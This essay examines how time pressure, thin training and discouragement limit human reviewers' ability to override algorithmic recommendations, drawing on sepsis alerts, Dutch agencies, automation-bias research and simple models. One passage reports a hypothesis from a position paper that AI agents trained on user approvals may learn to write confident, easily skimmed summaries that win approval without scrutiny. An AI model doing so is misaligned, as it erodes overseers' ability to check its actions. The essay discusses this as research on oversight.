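# How time pressure, thin training and discouragement reduce people's ability to override algorithmic recommendations

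## Formal authority and practical discretion

Many organisations use software to score people or recommend what to do with them, but leave the final decision to an employee. Hospitals use such software to warn of sepsis, job centres to profile unemployed people, and police forces to estimate the risk of domestic violence. The software may be a machine-learning model or a fixed set of rules. The employee is expected to catch the cases it gets wrong, an arrangement called human oversight or keeping a "human in the loop". Whether employees can do so depends on how much time they have, what they know, and what happens to them when they disagree with the software.

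Adam Hart, a nurse at St. Rose Dominican Hospital in Henderson, Nevada, faced such a decision a few years ago. According to Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room*, Hart was listening to the ambulance report on an elderly woman with dangerously low blood pressure when the hospital's electronic system flagged her for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection that needs early treatment. The charge nurse, who runs the shift, told Hart to take the woman to a room at once, check her vital signs and start intravenous fluids. Hart then saw a dialysis catheter below her collarbone. Her kidneys were not keeping up, and he warned that the usual large volume of fluid might collect in her lungs. The charge nurse cited the alert and repeated the instruction, but Hart refused. A physician who overheard the argument ordered dopamine instead, which raises blood pressure without adding fluid.

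This is Hart's account, and the hospital would not comment on the case. The magazine does not report whether the woman had sepsis, so the alert may have been correct about the infection and the standard treatment still wrong for her. The hospital did say that it regards AI as a tool that "supports, not supersedes" the judgement of its staff. This describes their *formal authority*, the right on paper to accept or reject what an algorithm recommends. *Practical discretion* is the share of recommendations that a person could examine and reject, given their time and skill and the consequences they would face. Hart was an experienced nurse with a catheter in plain view and a physician within earshot. If any one of these had been missing, he would have had the same formal authority, but the woman might well have been given the fluids.

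Sometimes workers have little formal authority to override an algorithm. Melissa Beebe, an oncology nurse at UC Davis Medical Center in Sacramento, was sure that a sepsis alert for one of her patients was wrong, because the algorithm did not account for the patient's leukaemia. Hospital rules still required nurses to follow the sepsis protocol, and she needed a physician's approval to override it, according to *Nurses vs. AI*, a Becker's Hospital Review summary of a Wall Street Journal report.

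### The five steps of an override

An *override* is a decision that departs from the algorithm's recommendation. On a screen it may be a single click, but the click comes at the end of some work, and more follows it. The reviewer has to:

1. notice that something is off;
2. gather evidence beyond the score;
3. judge whether the evidence outweighs the recommendation;
4. justify the departure to whoever asks;
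5. bear the consequences.

For Hart, the fourth step was an argument with the nurse in charge. The fifth step would have been much worse if he had been wrong, because he would have withheld standard treatment from a patient with a sepsis alert on her record.

Time pressure interferes most with the second step, because examining a patient or reading a file takes minutes while accepting a score takes seconds. It also interferes with the first step, because a reviewer who has time to look only at the score has nothing to compare it with. It affects the fourth step wherever reviewers must give written reasons for rejecting a score but not for accepting one.

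Thin training makes reviewers less able to notice and judge errors. A reviewer who has never seen the system fail does not know what a failure looks like. For this reason, *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), a paper on human oversight from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy watchdog for EU institutions, recommends that training include a sample of wrong recommendations. It adds that operators who feel unqualified tend to defer to the system's apparent expertise.

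Discouragement affects the last two steps. EDPS observes that operators may hold back from overriding a recommendation because they fear the consequences if it later proves correct. This fear also affects the earlier steps, because someone who expects trouble for overriding has little reason to start gathering evidence.

An override that fails at any of the five steps appears in the record simply as an acceptance. Easing the constraint at one step may also achieve nothing. For example, extra minutes per case do little for a reviewer whose manager forbids overrides.

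### Following too much and following too little

*Automation bias* is the tendency to follow automated advice without checking it against other evidence. It leads people to act on wrong recommendations (*commission errors*) and to miss problems because the system did not flag them (*omission errors*). *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) illustrates commission errors with a 1992 flight-simulator study in which an automated checklist wrongly advised pilots to shut down the engine that was not on fire. Of the pilots using the automated checklist, 75% shut down that engine, compared with 25% of those using a traditional checklist. The paper's example of an omission error is a pilot on autopilot who misses a drift in altitude because no alert sounds, although the altimeter shows it. Case-by-case review is a poor defence against omission errors, because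 when the system flags nothing, the reviewer often has no recommendation to reject.

The opposite failing is *algorithm aversion*, the tendency to reject algorithmic advice even when it is better than one's own judgement. For instance, people who have seen an algorithm make a mistake may discount its advice even though it still outperforms them. The goal should therefore be *corrective overrides*, which are overrides of wrong recommendations, rather than more overriding in itself.

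Jovchevski and colleagues further divide automation bias into a weak form, in which the operator never consults the contrary evidence, and a strong form, in which the operator attends to it but follows the system anyway. Both forms require the evidence to have been accessible, meaning that someone with the right expertise for the role could have recognised it with optimal effort. If workload or poor design made the evidence inaccessible in practice, they do not count the resulting error as automation bias.

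They also distinguish cases in which people comply because of institutional pressure. In one survey, many Canadian judges and lawyers did not consider risk-assessment tools especially reliable but preferred to use them because doing so lowered the professional risk of their decisions. American physicians who prescribe against the recommendations of NarxCare, a prescription-monitoring system, may be flagged as overprescribers and, in the worst case, can lose their licence.

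Two reviewers can approve the same wrong recommendation for different reasons. A *deferential* reviewer could have checked and rejected it but did not, while a *blocked* reviewer had no time to check it or would have faced serious consequences for rejecting it.

### From the front line to the screen

The gap between formal authority and practical discretion existed before scoring systems. In *Street-Level Bureaucracy*, Lipsky (1980) used the term "street-level bureaucrats" for teachers, police officers, welfare workers and other public employees who deal directly with citizens and have wide discretion over benefits and sanctions. He argued that their decisions and routines effectively become public policy, whatever the legislature intended. Their training and ideals call for responding to the individual, but huge caseloads and scarce resources force them to deal with people in bulk, and they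 develop routines that make this bearable. One routine Lipsky identified is "rubberstamping" applications. A recommendation on a screen gives an overloaded office one more routine that takes very little time.

Bovens and Zouridis (2002), in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, traced how computers changed one such office, the Dutch student-grant administration. Its officers originally had a great deal of leeway. They estimated the incomes of shopkeepers who kept poor accounts, and sometimes phoned students to ask how they were getting on. They also gave girls smaller grants, reasoning that girls could sew their own clothes, and a head of department turned down a student he had seen arrive by car.

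Computers came in the mid-1960s, at first to store data and print letters. Automating one step of the work meant standardising the step before it, which left officers less discretion. By the early 1980s officers were still formally responsible for assessing applications, but in practice "they merely pressed a button" to accept the computer's decision. Bovens and Zouridis call this stage the screen-level bureaucracy. After a new law in 1986, form processors replaced the officers, and a person assessed an application only if the student lodged an objection. By the end of the 1990s the office was becoming what Bovens and Zouridis call a system-level bureaucracy, in which hardly anyone handles individual cases. Discretion had moved to the designers who turn statutes into algorithms. These designers make choices about what the law means, and an administrative court rejected the way they had coded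 the rules on travel expenses.

Bovens and Zouridis see considerable advantages in this development. An expert system, for example, is not influenced by seeing who came by car. They cite research in comparable agencies which found that the legal quality of decisions rises strongly when expert systems support them fully. But most of the errors in that research arose where the system gave incomplete support and civil servants relied on it too heavily. In a footnote, they suggest that the screen-level bureaucracy may therefore be the "third-best option", the worst of their three. That possibility is troubling because most human oversight consists of a person in front of a recommendation.

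Their thesis concerns large agencies that make thousands of decisions under if/then rules, and they left open whether it extends to nursing, teaching or policing. Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens (2020), in *Automated Discretion*, report that later studies only partly confirmed it. Inspectors behaved strategically to protect their discretion, and in complex areas of law staff could still steer a case by how they entered information into the system. An employee who steers a case this way gets the outcome she wants without overriding anything, so staff can still have discretion even when the log records only acceptances.

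### Why keep a person in the decision

Even if software is more even-handed than an officer, one reason to keep the officer is that rules do not foresee everything. Under the old Dutch procedure for speeding, a prosecutor could reduce the fine if the driver proved that a traffic sign had been missing. The automated procedure that began in 1990 did not allow this. Bovens and Zouridis therefore recommend hardship clauses, which let officials depart from a rule when it produces a clearly unjust result. Medicine has a similar problem. Ziad Obermeyer, a professor of health policy at Berkeley, told Scientific American that models will never have all the data a clinician has, such as how a patient walks or answers questions.

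People also need someone to complain to, because an objection achieves little unless it reaches a person who can look at the case afresh and change the result. The legal idea of *meaningful human involvement* addresses this need by requiring reviewers to have the competence, information, time and authority to change the outcome.

The remaining reason is responsibility, for which Jovchevski and colleagues give the most developed argument. They argue that when a decision may gravely harm someone, the decision-maker must justify it with reasons specific to that case. An operator who saw contrary evidence and followed the system anyway can say only that the system has usually been reliable. Jovchevski and colleagues consider this insufficient, because the human was kept there to treat each recommendation as something that evidence could overturn. They even claim that harm caused by such deference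 is morally more troubling than the same harm from a machine that someone had openly authorised to decide.

Deference is often rational, because a reviewer who goes along with a system that is right more often than they are will make fewer mistakes. Jovchevski and colleagues largely accept this, and say human intervention may even be undesirable where a system reliably and significantly outperforms people at tasks that people cannot verify. They still see a problem in cases like that of a loan officer who thinks an applicant with irregular income is probably creditworthy, though without much confidence. The scoring system labels the applicant high-risk. The officer knows that the system's data underrepresent gig workers, which is a specific reason to trust this score less, but defers anyway because the system has a good general record.

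The reply is convincing for reviewers who know of a particular weakness, but much less so for those with only a hunch. It also supports a duty to examine recommendations, but is not evidence that examining them improves decisions. Reviewers cannot fulfil that duty if their caseload or the threat of penalties prevents them from examining recommendations. Responsibility then seems to lie largely with whoever set the caseload or penalties, and the EDPS warns organisations against scapegoating the people who supervise automated systems when errors occur.

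### How to read an override rate

The *override rate*, the share of recommendations that reviewers override, is easy to compute from a log, but a low rate is hard to interpret. It could result from a good algorithm, from reviewers who defer to it, or from reviewers who are prevented from overriding it, like the Polish job-centre advisers whose managers prohibited overrides in some instances. An external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases, an override rate of 5%. EDPS comments that such agreement may reflect trust in the tool but also raises doubts about how independent the officers' judgement was.

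Two hypothetical offices each decide 1,000 cases using the same algorithm, whose recommendations are wrong in 100 cases at each office. Every decision is yes or no, so an override either corrects an error or introduces one.

| Recommendation | Office A: accepted | Office A: overridden | Office B: accepted | Office B: overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right (900) | 890 | 10 | 855 | 45 |
| Wrong (100) | 60 | 40 | 95 | 5 |
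| Total (1,000) | 950 | 50 | 950 | 50 |

Both offices have an override rate of 5%. In Office A, 40 of the 50 overrides correct a wrong recommendation. The other 10 reject right ones, and reviewers accept 60 wrong recommendations, so 70 wrong decisions remain. In Office B, only 5 of the 50 overrides are corrective, and 140 wrong decisions remain. Each office would have had 100 wrong decisions without reviewers, so review reduced errors by 30 in Office A and increased them by 40 in Office B.

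Each corrective override removes an error and each mistaken override adds one, so review reduces the number of errors only if more than half of all overrides are corrective. This threshold changes when one kind of error does more harm than the other. For example, a missed case of sepsis may do more harm than a needless blood test.

An override rate is more informative when the algorithm's error rate is also known. If the algorithm made 100 wrong recommendations and reviewers overrode 50 recommendations, they must have accepted at least 50 wrong ones, however skilled they were. If only 10 recommendations were wrong, at least 40 of the 50 overrides were mistakes. But a log provides only the bottom row of the table. To fill in the rows above it, someone has to establish which recommendations were wrong, using appeals, later outcomes or a fresh review of a sample. Even then, Office A's reviewers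 could have accepted the 60 wrong recommendations because they deferred to the algorithm or because they were blocked from overriding it. Distinguishing between these explanations requires evidence of how many minutes each case got, what training the staff had, and what happened to colleagues who rejected recommendations.

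## Theory: how each constraint raises the cost of saying no

Time pressure, thin training and discouragement each make overriding harder in a different way. Three small models help to distinguish them, covering the minutes in a working day, how a reviewer weighs evidence, and what the reviewer stands to gain or lose. The numbers are illustrative rather than fitted to data, so the models show how the constraints work and interact, but not how large the effects are in any real office.

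### Minutes in the day

Suppose a reviewer has T minutes for N cases. Accepting a recommendation takes a minutes, including a look at the file. Overriding one takes b minutes, because the reviewer must gather evidence and write down reasons. A reviewer who overrides a share x of the cases needs N[(1 − x)a + xb] minutes. Setting this equal to T gives the largest share that the reviewer can override:

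x = (T/N − a) / (b − a)

Suppose a reviewer works a seven-hour day (420 minutes) and needs 5 minutes to accept a recommendation and 45 to override one. With 60 cases, the reviewer has an average of 7 minutes per case, 2 more than an acceptance needs. An override takes 40 minutes longer than an acceptance, so the reviewer can override at most 2/40 of the cases, or 5%. The table also assumes that 10% of recommendations are wrong, and its last column shows how many errors remain even if every override corrects one.

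| Cases a day | Minutes per case | Largest share overridden | Overrides a day | Wrong recommendations | Errors that must stand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 46 | 9.1 | 10.3% | 4.8 | 4.6 | 0 |
| 60 | 7.0 | 5% | 3.0 | 6.0 | 3.0 |
| 75 | 5.6 | 1.5% | 1.1 | 7.5 | 6.4 |
| 84 | 5.0 | 0% | 0 | 8.4 | 8.4 |

Raising the caseload by a quarter, from 60 cases to 75, cuts the number of possible overrides from three a day to about one. Accepting eight more cases takes 40 minutes, the same extra time that one override needs. At 84 cases, acceptances fill the whole day and leave no time for overrides, although the reviewer's formal authority is the same in every row.

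These are best-case figures because they assume that the reviewer knows at a glance which cases deserve the extra 40 minutes. Reviewers spend much of that time finding out whether the recommendation is wrong, and sometimes they end up accepting it. If half the recommendations that look suspicious turn out to be right, the reviewer with 60 cases corrects 1.5 errors a day instead of 3. A reviewer who picked three cases a day at random would find roughly one error every three days.

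Reviewers can free up time for overrides by accepting other recommendations faster. At 84 cases, cutting an acceptance from 5 minutes to 1 raises the maximum override rate from zero to 9%. But someone who spends only one minute on most files has little basis for choosing which to investigate. Making overrides quicker avoids this problem. At 60 cases, cutting an override from 45 minutes to 25 would raise the maximum rate to 10%, about as much as cutting the caseload to 46. A longer justification form that increased the override time to 65 minutes would lower the maximum rate to 3.3%.

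Some of those minutes are hard to save. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, observed that operators running an industrial process by hand might enter the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their turn to get a feel for what the process was doing. She argued that operators who have to take over quickly can act only on minimum information. A caseworker opening a stranger's file is in a similar position, although the file, unlike an industrial process, does not change while she reads it.

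### Evidence against a head start

Hurry also affects how well a reviewer decides a single case. Psychologists often describe quick choices between two options as a drift-diffusion process, in which noisy evidence accumulates until it reaches one of two limits and the person decides. Put "accept" at 0 and "override" at a, where a now stands for the amount of evidence a reviewer demands instead of a number of minutes. The reviewer starts at z, nearer to "accept", because the recommendation is already on the screen. When the recommendation is wrong, the evidence drifts towards "override" at an average speed v, which is higher for a skilled reviewer or a revealing file. If the noise has a variance of one per unit of time, the chance of an override is:

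P(override) = (1 − e^(−2vz)) / (1 − e^(−2va))

Suppose a reviewer starts 30% of the way to an override (z = 0.3a). A skilled, unhurried reviewer (v = 1, a = 2) overrides 71% of wrong recommendations. Time pressure makes the reviewer settle for less evidence, and with a = 1 the figure drops to 52%. If the reviewer is also less skilled (v = 0.5), it drops to 41%. A reviewer who learned nothing from the file would still override 30% of the time through noise alone, so review under both constraints is not much better than chance.

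The same formula gives the chance of overriding a right recommendation, if the evidence is equally strong in the other direction and v becomes −v. The results are less intuitive:

| Reviewer | Wrong recommendations overridden | Right recommendations overridden | Override rate if 10% are wrong | Share of overrides that are corrective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unhurried, skilled | 71% | 4% | 11% | 65% |
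| Hurried, skilled | 52% | 13% | 17% | 31% |
| Hurried, less skilled | 41% | 20% | 22% | 18% |

The override rate doubles from the top row to the bottom, while the reviewer performs worse. Without review, 1,000 cases would contain 100 errors. The unhurried reviewer reduces this to about 68, but the hurried one raises it to 164, and the hurried, less skilled one to 242. So a reviewer under pressure can do harm by overriding too much as well as too little, and an office that judged its oversight by the override rate would think the oversight was improving.

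This result assumes that the starting point does not move. If a hurried but skilled reviewer starts only 10% of the way to an override, she overrides 21% of wrong recommendations and 3% of right ones, and her overall override rate falls to 5%. Research on attention gives some reason to expect such a shift. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed experiments on automation bias and on complacency, the failure to monitor an automated system closely enough, and proposed a single explanation for both, based on attention. It found that complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and their manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. A caseworker who is also answering the phone and serving a queue may monitor the algorithm's recommendations less closely because they seem to need less attention than her other work. In the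 drift-diffusion model, divided attention would slow the drift of evidence and could also move the starting point towards "accept".

*A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* turns this kind of explanation into a computer simulation made of simple connected units. The simulation reproduces the basic complacency effect, the influence of task complexity and variable reliability, and the benefit of occasionally returning control to the operator. This is a useful check that the explanation is consistent, but researchers already knew about all of these effects, so the simulation has not passed the harder test of predicting a new one.

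Training increases v in this model, since a trained reviewer learns more from each minute with a file. General warnings about automation bias seem to help less. Gan and Gan (2026) report in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* that Parasuraman and Manzey's review found the bias in experts too, and that neither training nor instructions had prevented it.

### Who pays for a mistake

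A reviewer who has gathered evidence must still decide whether acting on it is worth the trouble. Let p be the reviewer's estimate of the chance that the recommendation is wrong. Overriding costs effort k in any case. With chance p it corrects an error, which the reviewer values at G, and with chance 1 − p it brings a penalty B1 for a wrong override. Accepting takes no extra effort but brings a penalty B0 if the recommendation was wrong. Overriding is therefore worth more than accepting when pG − (1 − p)B1 − k is greater than −pB0, which rearranges to:

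p > (k + B1) / (G + B0 + B1)

With G = 10, B0 = 2, B1 = 2 and k = 1, the threshold is 3/14, or 21%. Suppose the employer then introduces a longer form, which raises k to 4, and starts reprimanding staff for wrong overrides, which raises B1 to 8. The threshold rises to 12/20, or 60%. The form alone would have raised it to 43%, and the reprimands alone to 45%.

The reprimands create a *blame asymmetry*, in which a wrong override is punished more than a wrong acceptance. An employer could cancel this by punishing wrong acceptances too, but getting back to 21% would mean raising B0 from 2 to 38. Removing the form and the reprimands is much easier.

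If managers object to every override, right or wrong, the reviewer faces their disapproval whenever she overrides, so it belongs in k. Once k reaches G + B0, which is 12 in this example, the threshold is 100% and the reviewer accepts even a recommendation she knows is wrong. EDPS reports that managers in Polish job centres sometimes prohibited overrides, which came close to creating this situation. A penalty for wrong overrides alone cannot create it, because a reviewer who is certain that the recommendation is wrong does not expect to be penalised.

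Some discouragement can improve decisions by raising the threshold, if staff override on slight suspicion and a needless override does about as much harm as a missed error. If the harms are equal, the best threshold is 50%, so 60% is only a little too high and 21% is much too low. Reviewers who override at 21% confidence make nearly four mistaken overrides for each correction, which is sensible only if missing an error does nearly four times as much harm as a needless override.

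*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) gives a reason to think that reviewers are penalized more than their control justifies. In a *moral crumple zone*, the nearest human operator takes the blame for a failure, which protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. For example, a US regulation has for decades made the pilot in command "directly responsible" for an aircraft, even though software now controls most of a typical flight.

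Elish's leading example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away, but the control room had no direct indicator of the water level. Other readings misled the operators into thinking there was too much water, so they shut off emergency pumps that had started automatically. Over a third of the uranium core melted. Newspapers blamed human error, and a presidential commission wrote that without human failures the accident would have been minor. Elish points to the misleading control room, and to managers who had cut corners on valve tests and ignored a filter that kept clogging.

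Both accounts can be true. Misleading evidence led the operators to override an automatic system that was right. More care would not have helped much. In the drift-diffusion model, a reviewer with misleading evidence becomes more likely to make the mistaken override as she requires more evidence before deciding. In the example above, the probability rises from 52% to 71%.

Elish's cases do not show that blame always discourages overriding. At Three Mile Island, the press blamed people who intervened. After a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, attention turned to the safety driver, who had failed to intervene. Investigators found that the software had misclassified the pedestrian and that Uber's system had disabled the car's own emergency braking, but EDPS notes that the driver had been watching a television show on her phone. In the incentive model, if blame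 for both kinds of mistake rises to 8 and effort stays at 1, the threshold is 35%, compared with 45% when blame rises only for wrong overrides. Crumple zones therefore discourage overriding mainly where an employee who followed the recommendation can share the blame with the system, as the Canadian judges and lawyers who used risk tools for professional cover seem to have expected to do.

Elish acknowledges that the concept concerns public perceptions of blame, mainly in the United States, and not legal liability. She also discusses a counterexample, the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The press blamed the computer, but the accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when months of inquiry had already found the manufacturer at fault. A claims reviewer whose manager sees a wrong override the next morning can be blamed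 before any such inquiry.

### How the constraints compound

The evidence model is linked to the incentive model because the evidence a reviewer gathers determines how confident she can be. Suppose again that 10% of recommendations are wrong and that reviewers know this. When an unhurried, skilled reviewer has just enough evidence to override, the chance that the recommendation is wrong is 65%. The chance is 31% for a hurried, skilled reviewer and 18% for a hurried, less skilled one. These are the shares of corrective overrides in the table above.

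With these figures, no single constraint stops overrides, but any two together stop them completely. Discouragement raises the threshold from 21% to 60%, which an unhurried, skilled reviewer still exceeds. Hurry alone or weak skill alone leaves a reviewer 31% sure, which is above the 21% threshold. If she also faces reprimands, she is still 31% sure but needs to be 60% sure. A reviewer who is both hurried and weakly skilled falls short even of 21%.

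The break is this clean only because of the numbers chosen, but the mechanism applies more generally. Time pressure and weak skill lower the confidence a reviewer can reach, while discouragement raises the confidence she needs to override a recommendation. An organisation with all three problems could therefore fix one, see no change in its log, and wrongly conclude that the problem had never mattered.

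Skill also fades without practice, which was Bainbridge's main concern. Automation takes away the easy parts of a job and leaves people the parts that designers could not automate. Operators have to step in when something is wrong, which takes more skill than usual, but they have had less practice. Bainbridge noted that physical skills deteriorate without use and that people retrieve knowledge more easily if they use it often. People do not retain theory taught in a classroom without practical exercises. She worried that the automated plants of her day were "riding on" the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would not have. Her final irony was that the most successful systems, which rarely need intervention, may need the greatest investment in training.

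The crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009, another of Elish's cases, has several of these features. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot could no longer work normally, and control passed to two relatively junior pilots who had spent most of their hours in highly automated Airbuses. One pulled the nose up when recovering from the stall required pushing it down. At the steepest angles the computer classed its readings as invalid and the stall warning stopped, so the warning came back whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose. The aircraft hit the sea 4 minutes and 20 seconds after the sensors froze, killing all 228 people on board. Although the pilots were taking over in an emergency rather than overriding a recommendation, they had little recent practice, were under extreme time pressure and received misleading feedback. Investigators also cited poor communication and training.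 *Deskilling*, the loss of a skill through lack of practice after a system takes over the task, is one suggested explanation among several.

Gan and Gan formally model an organisation that uses both an automated checker and human experts to find errors. Expertise decays unless the organisation pays for practice. The better the checker, the fewer errors an extra unit of human skill catches while the checker is working, so the organisation pays for less practice. In their numerical illustration, which they did not fit to any real organisation, a better checker raises detection from 86.8% to 99.3% of errors while it works. When it first fails, the staff catch only 21.5% of errors on their own, compared with 75.0% in the organisation that had the weaker checker. Retraining closes most of this gap within ten periods, but it cannot improve decisions made before it takes effect.

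Gan and Gan's result holds only if people and the checker mostly do the same work. If a tool makes expert interpretation more valuable, the effect can reverse. Gan and Gan also assume that everyone knows when the checker has failed. A reviewer usually gets no sign that a recommendation is wrong, because it looks exactly like a right one.

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) separates judgement from the skill of checking output, and suggests that only the checking skill clearly erodes without practice. On this view, an experienced caseworker might keep her sense of what a family needs but lose the ability to spot that a score rests on an outdated income record. Some regulators already require practice. According to Gan and Gan, US reactor operators must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts each calendar quarter to keep an active licence. A comparable rule would require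 caseworkers to decide some cases each month without seeing a score.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, go further, claiming that "oversight degrades the overseer". They discuss AI agents, programs that carry out many steps by themselves and ask a user to approve some of them. Users who face a stream of these requests stop reading them closely, a problem known as approval fatigue. Developers may then treat the approvals as a sign of success and train the next version on them. That version could learn to produce confident, easily skimmed summaries that win approval without inviting scrutiny. In the drift-diffusion model, this would weaken the evidence that reaches the reviewer, so the drift rate v could fall even if her skills did not.

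This is a position paper, and its evidence for the effect in AI agents is preliminary. It consists of users' own reports of losing attention, studies of related tools, and brain recordings of people writing essays with a chatbot. The feedback loop is a hypothesis, and it requires a system that learns from approvals, which a fixed scoring formula does not do. Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that search engines return results for users to evaluate, while agents take actions that users must authorise. That reply is weaker for the software in hospitals and benefit offices, where a reviewer typically sees one score for one person and has more chance to learn when to trust it.

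### When deference is the better choice

An employee may accept nearly every recommendation because they cannot judge which ones to reject, not because they are biased or intimidated. Bainbridge asked how a human can decide which of a computer's decisions to accept when the computer makes them because human judgement is not good enough. She called this "an impossible task".

By the rules of probability, the evidence a reviewer needs before overriding depends on how often the algorithm is right. Suppose she wants to override only when the recommendation is more likely wrong than right. If the algorithm is right 90% of the time, she needs a warning sign at least nine times as common among wrong recommendations as among right ones. If it is right 98% of the time, the sign must be 49 times as common. The hurried, skilled reviewer in the drift-diffusion example stops at evidence only about four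 times as likely when the recommendation is wrong, so she should accept the recommendation. The earlier figures confirm this, since acting on her suspicions left 164 errors per 1,000 cases and accepting every recommendation would have left 100.

Checking can also take effort away from the main task. Bainbridge cites a study in which a computer aid made overall performance worse because operators still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer added to their workload. Gan and Gan similarly defend organisations that let skills decline. Managers foresee the loss, but accepting it can still be the cheapest course, so a weak human reserve need not be a sign of complacency.

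The argument is sound, but it takes the reviewer's constraints as given. Accepting every recommendation is the best response when the reviewer has only seven minutes and a thin file. With enough time, the same skilled reviewer would have cut the errors to 68 per 1,000 cases. Whoever sets the budget can reasonably ask whether 32 fewer errors per 1,000 cases are worth paying for extra staff, but that is a separate question from whether the reviewer behaved sensibly. An employer who gives reviewers too little time to do better than the algorithm cannot also present them as a safeguard against its errors.

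Average accuracy can also mislead. Suppose an algorithm is right for 90% of all patients but only 60% of those on dialysis. For a dialysis patient, a warning sign needs to be only one and a half times as common among wrong recommendations as among right ones to justify an override. Adam Hart, the nurse who refused to give fluids to a woman with a dialysis catheter, had a specific reason to doubt the standard response to the sepsis alert. Rational reviewers should therefore defer selectively, which requires somebody to know where the algorithm is weak. If every reviewer defers, the organisation loses one way of finding those weaknesses.

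### What data could refute

The time-budget model predicts that once reviewers reach their ceiling, each additional case reduces the number of overrides by a fixed amount, until there are none. Below the ceiling, caseload should make no difference. The model would be contradicted if an office's caseload doubled and its staff still made as many overrides, just as carefully, unless the office had been well below the ceiling or its staff had saved time elsewhere, for instance by only glancing at the cases they accept. To rule this out, researchers need to know the time spent on acceptances as well as on overrides.

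In the drift-diffusion model, time pressure makes overrides less accurate. Penalties for wrong overrides should make them more accurate, because only reviewers with strong evidence would still take the risk. When people override less, discouragement is therefore the likelier cause if the remaining overrides are right more often than before, and time pressure is likelier if they are wrong more often. The model also implies that overrides take longer than acceptances even without any paperwork, nearly twice as long with the numbers used here. Laboratory experiments offer the clearest test because they can vary the deadline and hold everything else constant.

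The incentive model would fail if overriding did not change after an employer removed its penalties and forms but kept caseload and training the same. If deference is rational, overrides should be concentrated in the kinds of case where the algorithm is weak, and they should increase if the algorithm gets worse. Mitchell and colleagues propose tracking whether reviewers disagree with the algorithm less as they tire. The algorithm's accuracy does not depend on the time of day, so a steady decline in disagreement over a shift would point to fatigue, provided that later cases are no easier. Even then, the extra deference might be rational, because a tired reviewer's own judgment may be less reliable.

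They also suggest planting known errors in a system's output to see whether reviewers catch them. This measures detection without waiting for appeals or later outcomes. But in 1983 Bainbridge warned against artificially raising a computer's failure rate to keep operators alert, because they would then stop trusting it. Planting only a few errors might avoid this, but a manager would then need months to tell a careless reviewer from an unlucky one.

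## Controlled experiments on time pressure

To find out whether a deadline makes people more deferential, researchers need to know how deferential people are without one. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022), in *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision-Making*, measured this in three Dutch experiments. Participants played members of a school board that had hired three teachers on trial and could keep only two. For each teacher, they saw a short written evaluation by a personnel officer and a score from 1 to 10 predicting future performance. The researchers told some participants that the score came from an algorithm and the rest that it came from consultants, and told everyone that it was 95% accurate. The teacher with the lowest score never had the worst written evaluation, so the two sources always conflicted.

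Few participants followed the score. In the first experiment, with 605 citizens, 11.5% dismissed the lowest-scoring teacher when the score came from an algorithm and 11.9% when it came from consultants. In a second experiment, with 904 citizens, the figures were 10.8% and 9.5%. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc conclude that there was no automation bias, by which they mean following an algorithm more readily than a human expert.

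That is a narrower question than whether people follow advice without checking it. Checking was also easy, because all the evidence fitted in one small table and participants had only one decision to make. The researchers excluded anyone who finished the questionnaire in under three minutes, which removed the most hurried participants. The experiments also cannot show whether the overrides corrected errors, because the teachers were fictional and there was no right choice. Someone who believed the 95% figure could reasonably follow the score.

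The second experiment also varied the name of the lowest-scoring teacher. Participants of Dutch descent followed the score 12.3% of the time when she had a Moroccan surname and 8.6% of the time when she had a typically Dutch one. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this *selective adherence*, the tendency to follow advice when it fits a stereotype. The evidence for it is thin, because the gap is statistically significant only in a test that rules out differences in the unexpected direction beforehand (p = 0.04, so chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in the expected direction about 4% of the time). The gap was also no larger for the algorithm's advice than for the consultants'.

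Among 1,345 civil servants in February 2021, both results were reversed. They followed the algorithm less often than they followed the consultants (4.8% against 8.6%), and followed a low score less often for the Moroccan-Dutch teacher (5.0%) than for the Dutch one (8.3%). A month earlier, the Dutch government had resigned over the childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority wrongly accused many families of fraud and used an algorithm that treated nationality as a sign of risk. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials wary. In support of this, the 498 civil servants who had not known that public bodies use algorithms did not differ significantly in how often they followed each source of advice.

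### What a deadline can change

A deadline can have three effects that are easy to confuse. People may accept more recommendations of every kind, they may accept more wrong recommendations (commission errors), or they may become less accurate with advice than they would have been working alone. Accepting more recommendations overall is not harmful in itself, because it also means accepting more good ones. Deadlines make unaided work worse too, so hurried people with advice should be compared with hurried people without it.

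Rice, Keller and colleagues (2009) asked participants to find targets in a simulated drone task, and varied the time available and the reliability of an automated aid. Participants depended on the aid more under time pressure, which improved their performance when the aid was highly reliable and worsened it when the aid was not.

In a separate 2009 experiment by Rice and Keller, operators with plenty of time tended to ignore a highly reliable aid and did worse than the aid would have done alone. Operators under time pressure complied with the aid and did as well as it or better. *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits*, a 2013 follow-up, describes these results and suggests that time pressure helps only when the target is hard to find. A deadline can therefore correct algorithm aversion when people would otherwise reject good advice, but it doesn't make them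 better at telling good advice from bad.

### Logic puzzles with a one-minute timer

In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2024) gave online participants in the United States a puzzle about prescribing medicines to sick aliens. Each alien had a list of symptoms and its own rules linking symptoms to medicines. The best medicine scored 1, an acceptable but inferior one 0.5 and a wrong one 0. The simulated AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, an inferior one 20% and a wrong one 20%, so it would have averaged 0.70 on its own.

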